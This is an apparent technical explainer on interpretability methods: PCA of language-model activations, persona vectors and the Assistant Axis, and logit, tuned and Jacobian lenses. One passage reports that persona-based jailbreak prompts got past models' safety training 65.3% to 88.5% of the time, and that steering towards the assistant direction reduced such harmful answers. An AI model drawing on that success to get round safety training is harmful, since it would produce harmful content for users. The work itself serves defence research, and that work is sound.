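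The result depends on grouping the activations by the model's own choices. The last tokens of the reasoning may name the chosen button, and activations in such an early layer still largely reflect the tokens, so the result may come from the button's name rather than the choice. Linear classifiers trained at one reasoning level failed at the other, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, where the same letter produces the same activation at both levels. Guiomar and colleagues describe their result as correlational and suggest interventions as the next step.

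### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

In a third design, each row of the matrix is an average that represents a whole concept. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied this design to the characters a chat model can play. They used another language model to help list 275 roles, including "reviewer", "pirate" and "ghost". For each role, they wrote five instructions and combined them with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. A judge model sorted these into full role-play, partial role-play (where the model still identifies as an AI) and no role-play.

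Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play. This gave between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model. They subtracted the mean vector to remove what the roles have in common, then ran PCA. It took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. But on 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components of this persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance.

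In all three models, the first component had roles such as "bard", "trickster" or "ghost" at one end and roles such as "reviewer" and "evaluator" at the other. Role scores on this component correlated above 0.92 between models. Lu and colleagues also projected the model's average activation in its default role, the helpful assistant, onto the components. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default was 0.03 from one end of the first component and well inside the range on the next nine. They did not include the default activation in the PCA, so its position is a useful test of the interpretation.

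They then defined the Assistant Axis without PCA, as the default activation minus the mean of the full role-play vectors. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. That is far more than chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the angle between the two directions could still be nearly 45°. The agreement is informative because the first component shows how the roles differ from one another, while the Assistant Axis shows how the default differs from their average.

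Steering along either direction had similar effects. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human life story or a new name when asked who they were. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that use a persona to get around the models' safety training. Without steering, these prompts worked 65.3% to 88.5% of the time.

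Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention that changes an activation only if its coordinate along the axis falls below a threshold. Applying it to the Assistant Axis at several layers cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The first component worked less well for this purpose, and in Llama 3.1 70B the default activation did not lie at either end of it. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means for other models.

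The three designs differ in what centring removes and in how they relate to the difference between two class means:

| Design | What PCA receives | What centring removes | Relation to a difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | One difference per pair | The concept, if the order is fixed; almost nothing, if it alternates | Similar direction if the average difference is large compared with the deviations |
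| Condition averages | One average per condition | The average of all conditions | Same direction if there are only two conditions |
| Persona vectors | One average per role and degree of role-play | What the roles share | Can differ, since the default assistant is not among the vectors |

### Separating the network from the selection

A component computed from selected inputs may reflect how the inputs were chosen as much as how the network represents them. Lu and colleagues' matrix could contain two vectors for the same role, one from responses that still mention being an AI and one from full role-play responses that don't. Some of the variance along a component running from "like the assistant" to "fully in character" may therefore come from this split. Repeating PCA on the full role-play vectors alone would test that. The choice of roles also matters, since a list of mostly professions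 would include fewer ghosts and tricksters, and the vectors would be less spread out at the "fully in character" end.

Rerunning the analysis on a second model doesn't necessarily separate persona from style. Lu and colleagues passed the chat model's responses through the base version of Gemma 2 27B and found nearly the same first three components, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. They conclude that these dimensions probably exist before the model is trained as an assistant. But both models processed the same texts, so the components could match because of differences in vocabulary and style, such as those between a poetic answer and a technical one. Responses that the chat model didn't write would help to separate the two.

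A researcher can use held-out prompts to test whether a component generalizes beyond the examples that produced it. The researcher fixes the component, its sign and the mean, then scores prompts with new wording and new subjects. Changing only the subject is not enough if every prompt uses the same template, because the component may encode the template's wording. With LAT, this risk is greatest when the instructions contain words such as "honest".

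For condition averages, a permutation test shows how large a component noise alone can produce. The researcher shuffles the assignment of inputs to conditions and recomputes the components. For paired prompts, swapping the members of a pair doesn't work as a control, because reversing a difference leaves its contribution to the covariance unchanged. A better comparison uses pairs in which both prompts have the concept or neither does. If the differences between these prompts vary just as much along the component, the component doesn't isolate the concept. Such comparisons matter most in small samples, because with five difference vectors the first component explains at least 20% of the variance even if the vectors are pure noise.

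Testing unrelated concepts can reveal a problem that shuffling misses. Gupta and colleagues used rainy and dusty Mondays to show that almost any added phrase moves a day slightly around the circle. A researcher using LAT can run a similar test by replacing "truthfulness" in the template with an unrelated word. If the new reading vector is almost the same as the old one, both probably reflect the act of rating a text.

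The remaining control is to intervene on the component's direction. Zou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention. Adding or suppressing a direction tests whether behaviour changes, removing it tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it after removing the concept tests whether it is sufficient. The experiment should include a random direction of the same length for comparison, since any large enough change can disrupt a network. It should also include ordinary inputs, since a component's influence depends on the dataset.

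## How can a component be described with token embeddings?

The usual method is to take the dot product of a component with the vector of every token in the vocabulary, then list the tokens with the highest and lowest results. If one end of the list contains "court", "judge" and "lawsuit", a researcher might call the component "law". The method takes little compute and needs no labelled data, but the list depends on which token vectors the researcher uses and how they scale them.

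### The procedure

Let u be a principal component of residual-stream activations, and let E be a matrix with one row e_w for every token w.

1. Choose the input embedding matrix or the unembedding matrix as E.
2. For the unembedding matrix, include the weights of the final normalisation.
3. Compute the dot product u · e_w for every token, or the cosine u · e_w / |e_w|. (The length of u is one.)
4. Sort the tokens and record the top and bottom 20 or 30, along with their values. Both ends matter because a component's sign is arbitrary.

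With the input matrix, the dot product u · e_w measures how closely the component u resembles the input embedding of token w. If the activations are the input embeddings themselves, this dot product differs from the token's score only by a constant, so the listed tokens are exactly the highest-scoring ones. In later layers, the blocks have added a great deal to the residual stream, but the dot product still measures only the component's resemblance to the input embedding.

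The unembedding matrix W measures a push towards an output token. Leaving normalisation aside, the logits for an activation x are:

Wx = Wμ + Σₖ sₖWuₖ

Each entry of Wuₖ is how much one token's logit rises when the score on component k rises by one. This is the component's whole effect on the logits at the last layer, but only its direct effect at earlier layers, where the component also changes the output of later blocks.

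The two matrices can give different descriptions of the same component. If a component is active when the current token is "New", its input list might start with "New" and its unembedding list with "York". Models that use one matrix for both purposes, such as Qwen2.5-3B-base according to *Probability Signature* (2025), produce only one list. "York" at the top could then mean that the token has just appeared or that the model predicts it next. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that sharing the matrix doesn't change what it does at the output. The ambiguity is in what the component represents, and resolving it requires checking which inputs score highly on the component.

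### Choices that change the ranking

Suppose a model's vectors have two coordinates and the component is u = (0.6, 0.8). The vector for "dog" is (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as the component. The vector for "the" is (4, 0), which is 53° away from the component and four times as long as the vector for "dog".

| Method | "dog" | "the" | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.00 | 2.40 | "the" |
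| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.60 | "dog" |
| Cosine after centring the token vectors | −0.40 | 0.40 | "the" |
| Dot product with normalisation weights (0.5, 2) | 1.46 | 1.20 | "dog" |

The dot product is the right measure of a component's direct effect on the logits, because that effect depends on the length of each token's unembedding vector. Raising the component's score by one adds 2.4 to the logit of "the" but only 1 to that of "dog". Cosine similarity is often better for finding the input tokens a component resembles, because with the dot product a few long vectors would appear in the lists of many components. But cosine similarity gives short vectors the same weight as long ones, including the vectors of rare tokens that training has barely changed.

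Centring subtracts the average token vector from every row of E. This shifts all the dot products by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The ranking by cosine can change, because centring alters the length and direction of each vector. If "dog" and "the" were the whole vocabulary, their average would be (2.3, 0.4), and the centred vectors would be (−1.7, 0.4) and (1.7, −0.4). "The" would then rank first by cosine as well as by dot product. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so centring rarely changes the vectors this much.

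Most transformers normalise the final activation before the unembedding, dividing it by its overall scale and multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) folds these weights into the unembedding matrix, which has the same effect as multiplying them into u first. With weights of 0.5 and 2, u becomes (0.3, 1.6), and "dog" now scores higher than "the" even by dot product. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and a researcher can apply this step to u too.

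The tokens' values matter as well as their order, since even a component with almost no effect on the logits has a top 20. The unembedding matrix amplifies some directions much more than others. A component in the weakly amplified directions will have small values for every token, and its list may be little more than noise. The component may still be important, because the least amplified directions matter disproportionately for next-token prediction, according to the title of the same paper.

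### Projecting u or comparing two activations

A researcher can also compute the logits at μ + cu and μ − cu, then rank the tokens by the difference. The component's standard deviation is a reasonable choice for c. Without normalisation, the difference is 2cWu, which gives the same ranking as projecting u alone.

Normalisation can reverse the ranking, because it divides the two activations by different scales. In the example, let the mean be (3, 1), let c be 1, and set all the normalisation weights to one. The normalisation divides each activation by its root mean square:

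| Token | Logit at μ − u | Logit at μ + u | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.94 | 1.26 | +0.33 |
| "the" | 5.64 | 5.06 | −0.58 |

The dot product suggested that u pushes towards "the" more than "dog", but moving along u actually lowers the logit of "the". For a small step, the change in the logits is proportional to:

W(u − (u · μ)μ/|μ|²)

The bracket contains u without its part along the mean. Moving along the mean only makes the activation longer or shorter, and normalisation undoes that. If u is perpendicular to the mean, the bracket is just u and the two methods give the same result. The simpler calculation is therefore safe only when the cosine between u and μ is near zero. In the example the cosine is 0.82, so the simpler calculation fails badly.

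Subtracting one set of logits from the other is essential. "The" has a higher logit than "dog" at both μ + u and μ − u, so without subtraction the top tokens at each end would look alike even though the component favours "dog". The unsubtracted logits are still useful for checking whether an ordinary change in the score is large enough to alter the model's top prediction, which a list of tokens can't show.

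At an intermediate layer, both methods still miss the effects of later blocks. Running the rest of the network from the two activations would include these effects, but the mean may be unlike any activation the network normally produces.

### The logit lens

These calculations grew out of the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. GPT-2 computes its logits by multiplying the final activation by its token matrix. nostalgebraist did the same with activations from earlier layers of the largest version, which has 48 layers and activations with 1,600 coordinates. The earliest layers gave nonsense or very simple guesses, while the middle layers often had the eventual prediction among their top candidates. Partway through the word "autoregressive", for example, the top guess would have completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers corrected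 it.

The post gives two reasons why this works. Each block adds to the residual stream, so a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer unless training encourages a change. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that it works, because a network could rotate its activations at every layer and undo the rotations at the end. Its predictions would be the same, but the logit lens would produce gibberish. Tuned, Jacobian and contextual lenses are designed to correct for such differences between layers.

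nostalgebraist expected the early layers to resemble the input, since GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output. Instead, the activations looked more like the final output than the input after just one layer. A further check showed that the input doesn't vanish completely. The current token often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of about 50,000, and "plasma" stayed unusually prominent in a sentence where the model would need to repeat it. A list of the top 20 tokens would miss most of these traces.

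A lens reading describes a single activation, while a component describes how activations differ from one another. In the formula for Wx, the reading of an activation is the reading of the mean plus the sum of each component's token values multiplied by the activation's score on that component.

### Token lists for a network's weights

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied the idea to the vectors that MLPs add to the residual stream. Each neuron in an MLP has a fixed output vector v, and the block adds v multiplied by the neuron's current activation m. If p(w) is the probability of token w according to the logit lens, the addition changes it to:

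p′(w) = p(w) exp(m e_w · v) / Z

Z is the average of exp(m e_w · v) over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token's probability rises only if its factor, exp(m e_w · v), exceeds Z, so a token with a positive m e_w · v can become less probable if other tokens have larger values. Geva and colleagues say that a positive value raises a token's probability and a negative one lowers it, which is not strictly correct. The same formula applies to a principal component, with the change in its score in place of m.

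To test whether people could interpret these vectors, graduate students in language processing examined a sample of ten per layer from GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They looked for patterns shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens belonged to some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In WikiLM, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", while another promoted "which", "whose" and "whom".

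The summed output of a whole MLP was harder to interpret than its parts. In GPT-2, 46% of its top tokens fitted a pattern, but most of these patterns were punctuation or very common words, and excluding them lowered the share to 11.8%. A few very strong vectors seem to dominate the sum, and large principal components may be hard to interpret for a similar reason.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method to all the main weight matrices of GPT-2 medium, including those in the attention blocks. They also considered replacing the token matrix with its pseudo-inverse. For a component u, the dot product measures how well u matches each token separately, while the pseudo-inverse would find a weighted sum of token vectors that adds up to u. Such a sum can spread over the whole vocabulary, and Dar and colleagues found that its top entries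 represented the original vector poorly.

Their examples of readable MLP vectors are more coherent than a random sample would be, because they chose them from the roughly 5% of input and output vector pairs whose top 100 tokens overlapped by at least 15%. They also searched for vectors that matched a chosen topic. For example, they subtracted the mean embedding from the embeddings of words such as "cm", "kg" and "inches", averaged the results, and looked for MLP vectors that had a high dot product with that average. Researchers can search principal components in the same way, with the advantage that they must name the concept before they see the results.

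In a 2022 forum post, two researchers applied token projection to the singular vectors of GPT-2's weight matrices. The leading singular vectors are the directions that a matrix stretches most. In one late attention head of GPT-2 medium, different vectors had token lists about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The researchers labelled 960 MLP directions by hand in about six hours, accepting a list if roughly 70% to 80% of its tokens fitted a theme. They accepted a larger share of the lists in deeper layers. The first singular vector was usually an exception, with the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other.

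Some vectors had a clear theme at both ends, such as fire and ice. Removing the fire direction from an attention head made the model less likely to predict "fire" in a suitable sentence, while removing other directions had less effect. But removing one direction from one block rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, probably because other blocks do similar work.

These singular vectors are not principal components of activations. Suppose a weight matrix M turns an input x into Mx. If the inputs have covariance matrix C, the outputs have covariance matrix:

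MCMᵀ

If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the eigenvectors of this matrix are the singular vectors of M on the output side. Real inputs vary far more in some directions than in others, so the eigenvectors and singular vectors generally differ. The residual stream also contains the outputs of every earlier block, not just the output of one matrix. Readable singular vectors therefore don't guarantee readable components. A commenter on the post also pointed out that a singular value decomposition of a table of word counts in documents gives readable dimensions without any neural network. A coherent list can therefore reflect which words tend to appear together and reveal little about how the model works.

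### Text embeddings and their first component

In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) applied token projection to the embeddings of whole texts, and then to the first principal component of those embeddings. They studied eight text embedders, which turn a text into one vector for search and comparison. All eight were built from language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Some are prompted to give the meaning of the text in one word. Others have had contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes other vectors apart. Two use both methods.

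Nie and colleagues embedded each of 10,000 Wikipedia texts with text embedders and with the language models those embedders were built from, then computed each embedding's dot product with every row of the unembedding matrix. For a sentence about a composer whose music for a game needed Persian elements, the top tokens from GPT-Neo included "in", "the" and a comma, while those from an embedder built from it included "Persian", "music" and "musical". Some lists also contained related words that were not in the text, such as "Nintendo" for a sentence about a game released on the Game Boy Advance.

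The simplest measure, whether any of the top ten tokens occurred in the text, did not show this difference. Apart from LLaMA, both the original models and the embedders usually had at least one match, because "the" counts. The embedders did better when Nie and colleagues counted how many different tokens matched across the whole dataset.

To find out what had changed, they computed a singular value decomposition of the original model's embeddings. For each singular direction uⱼ, they then measured the average change:

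vⱼ = average over texts of (ĥᵢ − hᵢ) · uⱼ

Here hᵢ is the original embedding of text i and ĥᵢ is the embedder's version. The change was much larger along the first direction than along the others. In six of the eight embedders, the average coordinate along this direction fell considerably. The exceptions were GritLM and LLaMA with only the one-word prompt. GritLM, which had also continued training on next-token prediction, showed a small increase. Nie and colleagues attribute LLaMA's result to its being a weak embedder.

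Nie and colleagues then split each original embedding into its part along u₁ and the rest, and calculated how much each part added to the logits. The part along u₁ added much more to the logits of uninformative tokens than to those of meaningful ones. When they shifted a GPT-Neo embedding along u₁ by about v₁, tokens related to the text rose to the top. Examples from three other pairs of models gave similar results, though the size of the effect varied. They conclude that the original embeddings already align with a text's key tokens, but that the first principal component hides this.

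### Is the first component just the mean?

Nie and colleagues describe a singular value decomposition but don't mention centring. If they didn't centre the embeddings, what they call the first principal component may be mostly the mean embedding μ.

Let σ₁ be the largest standard deviation of the embeddings in any direction, and θ the angle between u₁ and μ. The leading eigenvalue of the uncentred matrix C + μμᵀ is at least |μ|², because the matrix already has that much along μ. It is also at most σ₁² + |μ|² cos²θ. Combining the two gives:

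sin θ ≤ σ₁ / |μ|

For example, if the mean embedding has length 10 and σ₁ is 2, the first component is at most 12° from the mean. The component could account for a very large share of the sum of squares, but we would learn almost nothing from this about how the texts differ.

The same function words dominated the lists for unrelated texts, as we would expect if all the embeddings shared a large vector. A component computed after subtracting the mean would instead push towards its tokens for some texts and away from them for others. Measuring the cosine between u₁ and the mean embedding would show whether this explanation is right.

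Even with centring, the measurements would provide little information about variation. The average change vⱼ equals the difference between the two models' mean embeddings along uⱼ, so it misses changes that cancel out across texts. The shift along u₁ is also the same for every text, so it leaves the covariance matrix and all the centred principal components unchanged. If u₁ points along the mean, shifting by −|μ| is centring, which is also the first step of Mu and Viswanath's remedy for word vectors.

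The finding still suggests that researchers should subtract the mean embedding before listing a text's top tokens. But it doesn't show that uninformative tokens describe the direction along which texts vary most, because computing that direction requires a centred PCA.

### How much information a token list keeps

Nie and colleagues also tested token projection as a search method. They replaced each document's embedding with its values for the top 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, and expanded each query with up to 100 tokens from the query's own list. They scored each document's relevance by summing its values for the tokens in the expanded query. The results below are for three of their four test collections. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. BM25 is a standard word-matching method, and SPLADEv2 is a trained model that also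 represents documents by weighted tokens.

| Method | NFCorpus (medicine) | SciFact (scientific claims) | ArguAna (arguments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec, full embedding | 0.393 | 0.789 | 0.575 |
| LLM2Vec, tokens only | 0.326 | 0.669 | 0.481 |
| GritLM, full embedding | 0.409 | 0.792 | 0.632 |
| GritLM, tokens only | 0.336 | 0.703 | 0.526 |
| BM25 | 0.325 | 0.665 | 0.315 |
| SPLADEv2 | 0.334 | 0.693 | 0.479 |

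The token versions kept 82% to 89% of the full embeddings' scores and used about 13% of the arithmetic to compare a query with the documents. These figures are slightly optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the best settings on the test collections themselves. The LLM2Vec version also scored lower than SPLADEv2 on two of the three collections.

A thousand weighted tokens can therefore preserve much of an embedding, but a list that long is impractical to read when interpreting a component. *AlgoTrace* (2025) tested shorter lists on vectors that represent basic steps in a language model's reasoning. For each vector, the researchers kept the probabilities of its top 100 tokens and searched for a new vector that reproduced them. The new vector usually failed to match the original's full effect, so some of what a vector does cannot be recovered from its top 100 tokens, let alone its top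 20.

Nie and colleagues failed to find the alignment in many embedders with fewer than a billion parameters, including SimCSE, Contriever and E5, although earlier work had found it in three models of that size. They studied only English embedders. Shifting the first component did not make an original model as good as a trained embedder.

### Baselines for judging a list

People are good at finding themes in lists of words. Token lists for random matrices showed no apparent structure in the 2022 forum post, but Geva and colleagues' annotators found patterns in 16% to 23% of the top tokens from random vectors. Judging a component's list therefore requires comparing it with lists from suitable controls, rated in the same way.

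Random directions are the most important control. Related tokens have similar vectors, so a direction that happens to match "dog" will probably match "Dog" and "dogs" too. In a space with 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a token vector has a standard deviation of about 0.036. Among 50,000 unrelated token vectors, the highest cosine would typically be about 0.15, so a component whose best match is 0.15 matches no better than a random direction would.

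Geva and colleagues gave their random vectors the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones, so that a difference in scale would not skew the comparison. A stricter control for PCA is to draw random directions from the space spanned by the leading components. If the token lists for these directions are as coherent as those for the components, the subspace may be meaningful, but the individual components are no more meaningful than other directions in it.

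To test the raters rather than the directions, a researcher can shuffle the vocabulary, keeping the token vectors but assigning words to them at random. Any theme a rater finds in the resulting lists is then the rater's invention. Shuffling only among words of similar frequency is best. Otherwise, a real list of common words will look different from the shuffled lists just because its words are common.

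As a control, Dar and colleagues used 60 film reviews to compare the top 100 tokens of a real activation with those of the weight vectors most active in the same layer. The overlap was larger than with an activation chosen at random, but part of it is automatic because the activation already contains the layer's output. A similar problem would arise if a researcher compared a component's token list with lens readings of the activations that score highest on that component. The component contributes to those readings, so some of its tokens should appear in them even if the label is wrong.

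The raters should not know which lists come from components. In one test, they see a component's list and a control list side by side and choose the more coherent one. A rater who guesses would choose the component's list in at least 15 of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. In another test, one rater writes a label from half of a component's top tokens, and a second rater uses the label to pick out the other half from a mixture that includes unrelated words of similar frequency. This penalises vague labels such as "general vocabulary", which fit almost anything.

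A language model can rate many more lists than people can, but it needs the same controls. In the forum post, GPT-3 invented themes for incoherent lists when its prompt contained too many examples with themes, and called everything uninterpretable when the prompt contained too many without. The researchers added a second prompt to check each proposed label, which reduced the invented themes but also rejected some sensible labels.

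The more lists raters examine, the more will seem meaningful by chance. Comparing both ends of 50 components with two token matrices produces 200 lists. If raters find a theme in one random list out of ten, about 20 of the 200 would seem meaningful even if none of the components were. Publishing the number of lists examined and the lists nobody could label lets readers judge how much the best examples prove.

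## When do token descriptions mislead, and what corrects them?

A token list can mislead because later layers transform the direction before it reaches the unembedding matrix. The list can also be close to noise if the unembedding matrix barely responds to the direction, or incomplete if no single token names the concept. Several newer readouts, usually called lenses, correct some of these problems. Most were built to read whole activations, so they need some adapting to read a single component.

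### Later layers change the direction

The logit lens multiplies a direction by the unembedding matrix, ignoring the layers in between. Suppose the vector for "rain" is (1, 0), the vector for "coat" is (0, 1), and a component from an early layer is u = (0.6, 0.8). The logit lens gives 0.8 for "coat" and 0.6 for "rain". But if the later layers multiply the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5 on average, the component becomes (1.8, 0.4) and mainly promotes "rain".

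*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares several lenses on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. To answer one test question with "red", the model first had to think of Mars. In the upper layers the logit lens returned both "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". A lens that estimates the effect of the later layers returned "color" in some of those lower layers, so the logit lens had missed information that was present there.

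An incoherent list for an early component is therefore weak evidence that the component is meaningless.

### Directions that the unembedding suppresses

The singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix W gives perpendicular directions vᵢ and a singular value σᵢ for each, which measures how much W amplifies that direction. The total squared effect of a component on the logits is:

|Wu|² = Σᵢ σᵢ² (vᵢ · u)²

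A component u has an unreliable token list if it lies mostly along directions where the unembedding matrix W has small singular values. You can check for this by subtracting the average row from W, which removes changes that raise all the logits equally, and then dividing |Wu|² by its average over random directions. A result of 0.01 means the component moves the logits a tenth as far as a typical direction does.

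Nicola Cancedda studied these suppressed directions in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024). He sorted the singular directions into bands and filtered activations one band at a time. Attention sinks, which are tokens that receive attention from many other tokens, had large coordinates in the most suppressed bands. Removing large parts of the spectrum did little harm to predictions as long as the filtering preserved the attention sinks.

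This matters for PCA because the tokens that receive the most attention often have massive activations, which can dominate the first component. Such a component could have the largest variance in the layer and play an essential role in attention, yet have a meaningless token list.

A suppressed direction can also affect the output through the final normalisation, and no token list can show this effect. Suppose the part of an activation that W can read has length 3, and a suppressed part grows from 0 to 4. The total length grows from 3 to 5, so the normalisation shrinks the readable part by 40%. If there were only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, their logits would become 1.2 and 0, and the probability of the first would fall from 88% to 77%. The component makes the model less confident without favouring any particular word.

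### Measuring the overlap with token embeddings

Principal angles measure how much two subspaces overlap. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of U are the q leading components and the columns of T are perpendicular unit vectors that span the token subspace, the singular values of UᵀT are the cosines of these angles.

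The dimension of the token subspace has to be limited, because a vocabulary's tens of thousands of vectors normally span the whole residual stream. Every component then lies inside their span, and all the angles are zero. The subspace spanned by the m leading singular directions of the token matrix, with m well below the width d, is more informative.

For a random subspace of components with q ≤ m, the average squared cosine is:

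(1/q) Σᵢ cos²θᵢ ≈ m/d

By chance, one component and one token have a typical cosine of 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, that is 1/64, or about 89.1°. For one component and a token subspace of 1,000 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.49 and the angle is about 60°. With 50 components and the same token subspace, the smallest principal angle would be about 54° by chance, because it measures the best match between the two subspaces. An angle of 55° would then look like substantial overlap, even though it is no closer than chance.

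An overlap above chance can still mislead. If the activations and the token vectors share one very large coordinate, their leading directions will agree on it regardless of what the tokens mean. Centring both sets and removing such coordinates before comparing them reduces the problem.

### The predicted token and the main axes

In a 2026 forum post, Guda measured the angle between the main axes of variance and the unembedding vector of the token the model predicts. The prompts were 224 short questions, 96 story openings, and 84 texts that included mathematics, code and several languages. Averaged over the layers, the angle was about 84° to 87° in all three sets. It narrowed somewhat near the final layer, but the predicted token's vector never came close to the main axes.

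Guda considers this striking because the whole residual stream feeds into the unembedding matrix. But almost any two directions in a space with this many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The models had between 2,880 and 8,192 coordinates, so two random directions would typically be 88.9° to 89.4° apart. Angles of 84° to 87° have cosines of 0.10 to 0.05, about three to nine times the chance level. If these are angles to single axes, the predicted token is more aligned with those axes than a random direction would be.

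If the reported angles are to a subspace spanned by several axes, most of their range would be close to chance. The variation among the story prompts was spread over about 14 effective dimensions, and a random direction would lie 86° to 88° from a subspace of that size.

The number of different predictions also limits how closely one component can match them all. Suppose 84 prompts lead to 84 different tokens whose vectors are perpendicular. The squared cosines between any direction and these vectors add up to at most 1, so the typical cosine is at most 1/√84, or about 0.11, which corresponds to an angle of about 84°. Even a component built entirely from these vectors would typically be about 84° from each of them. In practice, many prompts share a prediction and token vectors overlap, so better alignment is possible. Still, a large angle alone doesn't show that models keep their predictions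 away from the main axes.

A component perpendicular to the predicted token's vector can still change the prediction by changing the logits of other tokens. Suppose the vectors for "dog" and "cat" are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2, 0). The logits are 2 for "dog" and 1.2 for "cat". Moving the activation by 1.5 along (0, 1), which is perpendicular to "dog", leaves the logit of "dog" at 2 but raises that of "cat" to 2.4, so "cat" becomes the prediction.

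Guda found an effect of this kind in ten chat models. He removed the predicted token's direction from the activations, ran PCA on the rest, and took the leading few components. He then applied the same random rotation within their subspace at every generation step, about 70% of the way through the network. This changed the first generated word for 64% of the story prompts, even though the rotation left the predicted token's direction intact. As a control, rotating a random 12-dimensional subspace left the text unchanged for about 23 tokens on average. Guda acknowledges that this control isn't entirely clean. Rotating the leading components moves the activation much further, because they have far more variance than a random subspace.

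### Concepts without a token

A vocabulary consists mostly of short words and fragments. In Gurnee and colleagues' examples, "blackmail" appears in a token readout only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". "Prompt injection" appears as two separate tokens that the reader must combine. Many abstract concepts have no short name and may appear in a readout as dozens of loosely related tokens.

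The vectors in *AlgoTrace* represent steps in a procedure, such as going to the nearest unvisited city when planning a route. To find these vectors, the researchers took activations from the language model Phi-4 as it worked through problems, sorted them into 50 clusters, and averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads over the tokens in each cluster. Adding one of these vectors to the residual stream should make the model take the corresponding step more often.

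As the previous section mentioned, vectors rebuilt from their top 100 tokens usually lacked part of the original effect. This may be because the probabilities of 100 tokens impose only about 100 constraints on a vector with thousands of coordinates, so many different vectors meet them. These vectors can differ in suppressed directions, in their effects on later layers and in the tokens below the top 100.

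### The tuned lens

Belrose, Furman and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). It inserts a learned map between an intermediate layer and the unembedding matrix:

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Ah + b))

Here h is the activation, and each layer has its own matrix A and constant vector b. Training runs the frozen network on ordinary text and adjusts A and b so that the lens's predictions match the network's final predictions as closely as possible. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

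For a component u, the natural tuned-lens score of token w is e_w · Au, where e_w is the token's unembedding vector and A is the lens's learned matrix. The lens's constant b drops out because a component is a difference between activations and b is the same for all of them. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, A was close to the identity and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b. The two methods' token vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in those layers. The tuned lens would therefore give a component almost the same token list as the logit lens in the layers where the list most needs correction.

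The other problem is that the tuned lens learns correlations. A least-squares version shows how this affects a component. If z is the final activation and sₖ the score on component k, the best linear map gives:

Auₖ = Cov(z, sₖ) / λₖ

The lens labels a component using the average difference in the final activation that accompanies a one-unit difference in the component's score, whether or not the component causes it. Suppose a component tracks accented letters, but the later layers don't use it because attention supplies the information that the text is French from elsewhere. The final activation still favours French words whenever the score is high, so the lens would label the component with French words.

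Gurnee and colleagues found a related failure when reading whole activations. On the question about Mars, the tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards because it had learned to predict the answer. "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. On two of their six sets of prompts, the tuned lens recovered almost none of the intermediate concepts.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replace the learned map with an average of the network's own derivatives. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. For layer ℓ they compute:

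J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and a set of texts. It therefore includes effects on later tokens as well as on the next one. Reading an activation then works as in the logit lens, with J_ℓh in place of h:

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J_ℓh))

The standard version of the lens uses 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each that resemble the model's training data. The lens is not fitted to the model's predictions. It outperformed the logit and tuned lenses with as few as 10 texts, and adding more improved it modestly.

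Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on prompts where they knew which unspoken concept the model had to work out. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets of prompts. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two sets and large on the other four. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they want to read the intermediate steps, not the answer.

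Interventions gave similar results. Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" inside the network changed the answer to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time, while swaps along the other lenses' directions succeeded substantially less often.

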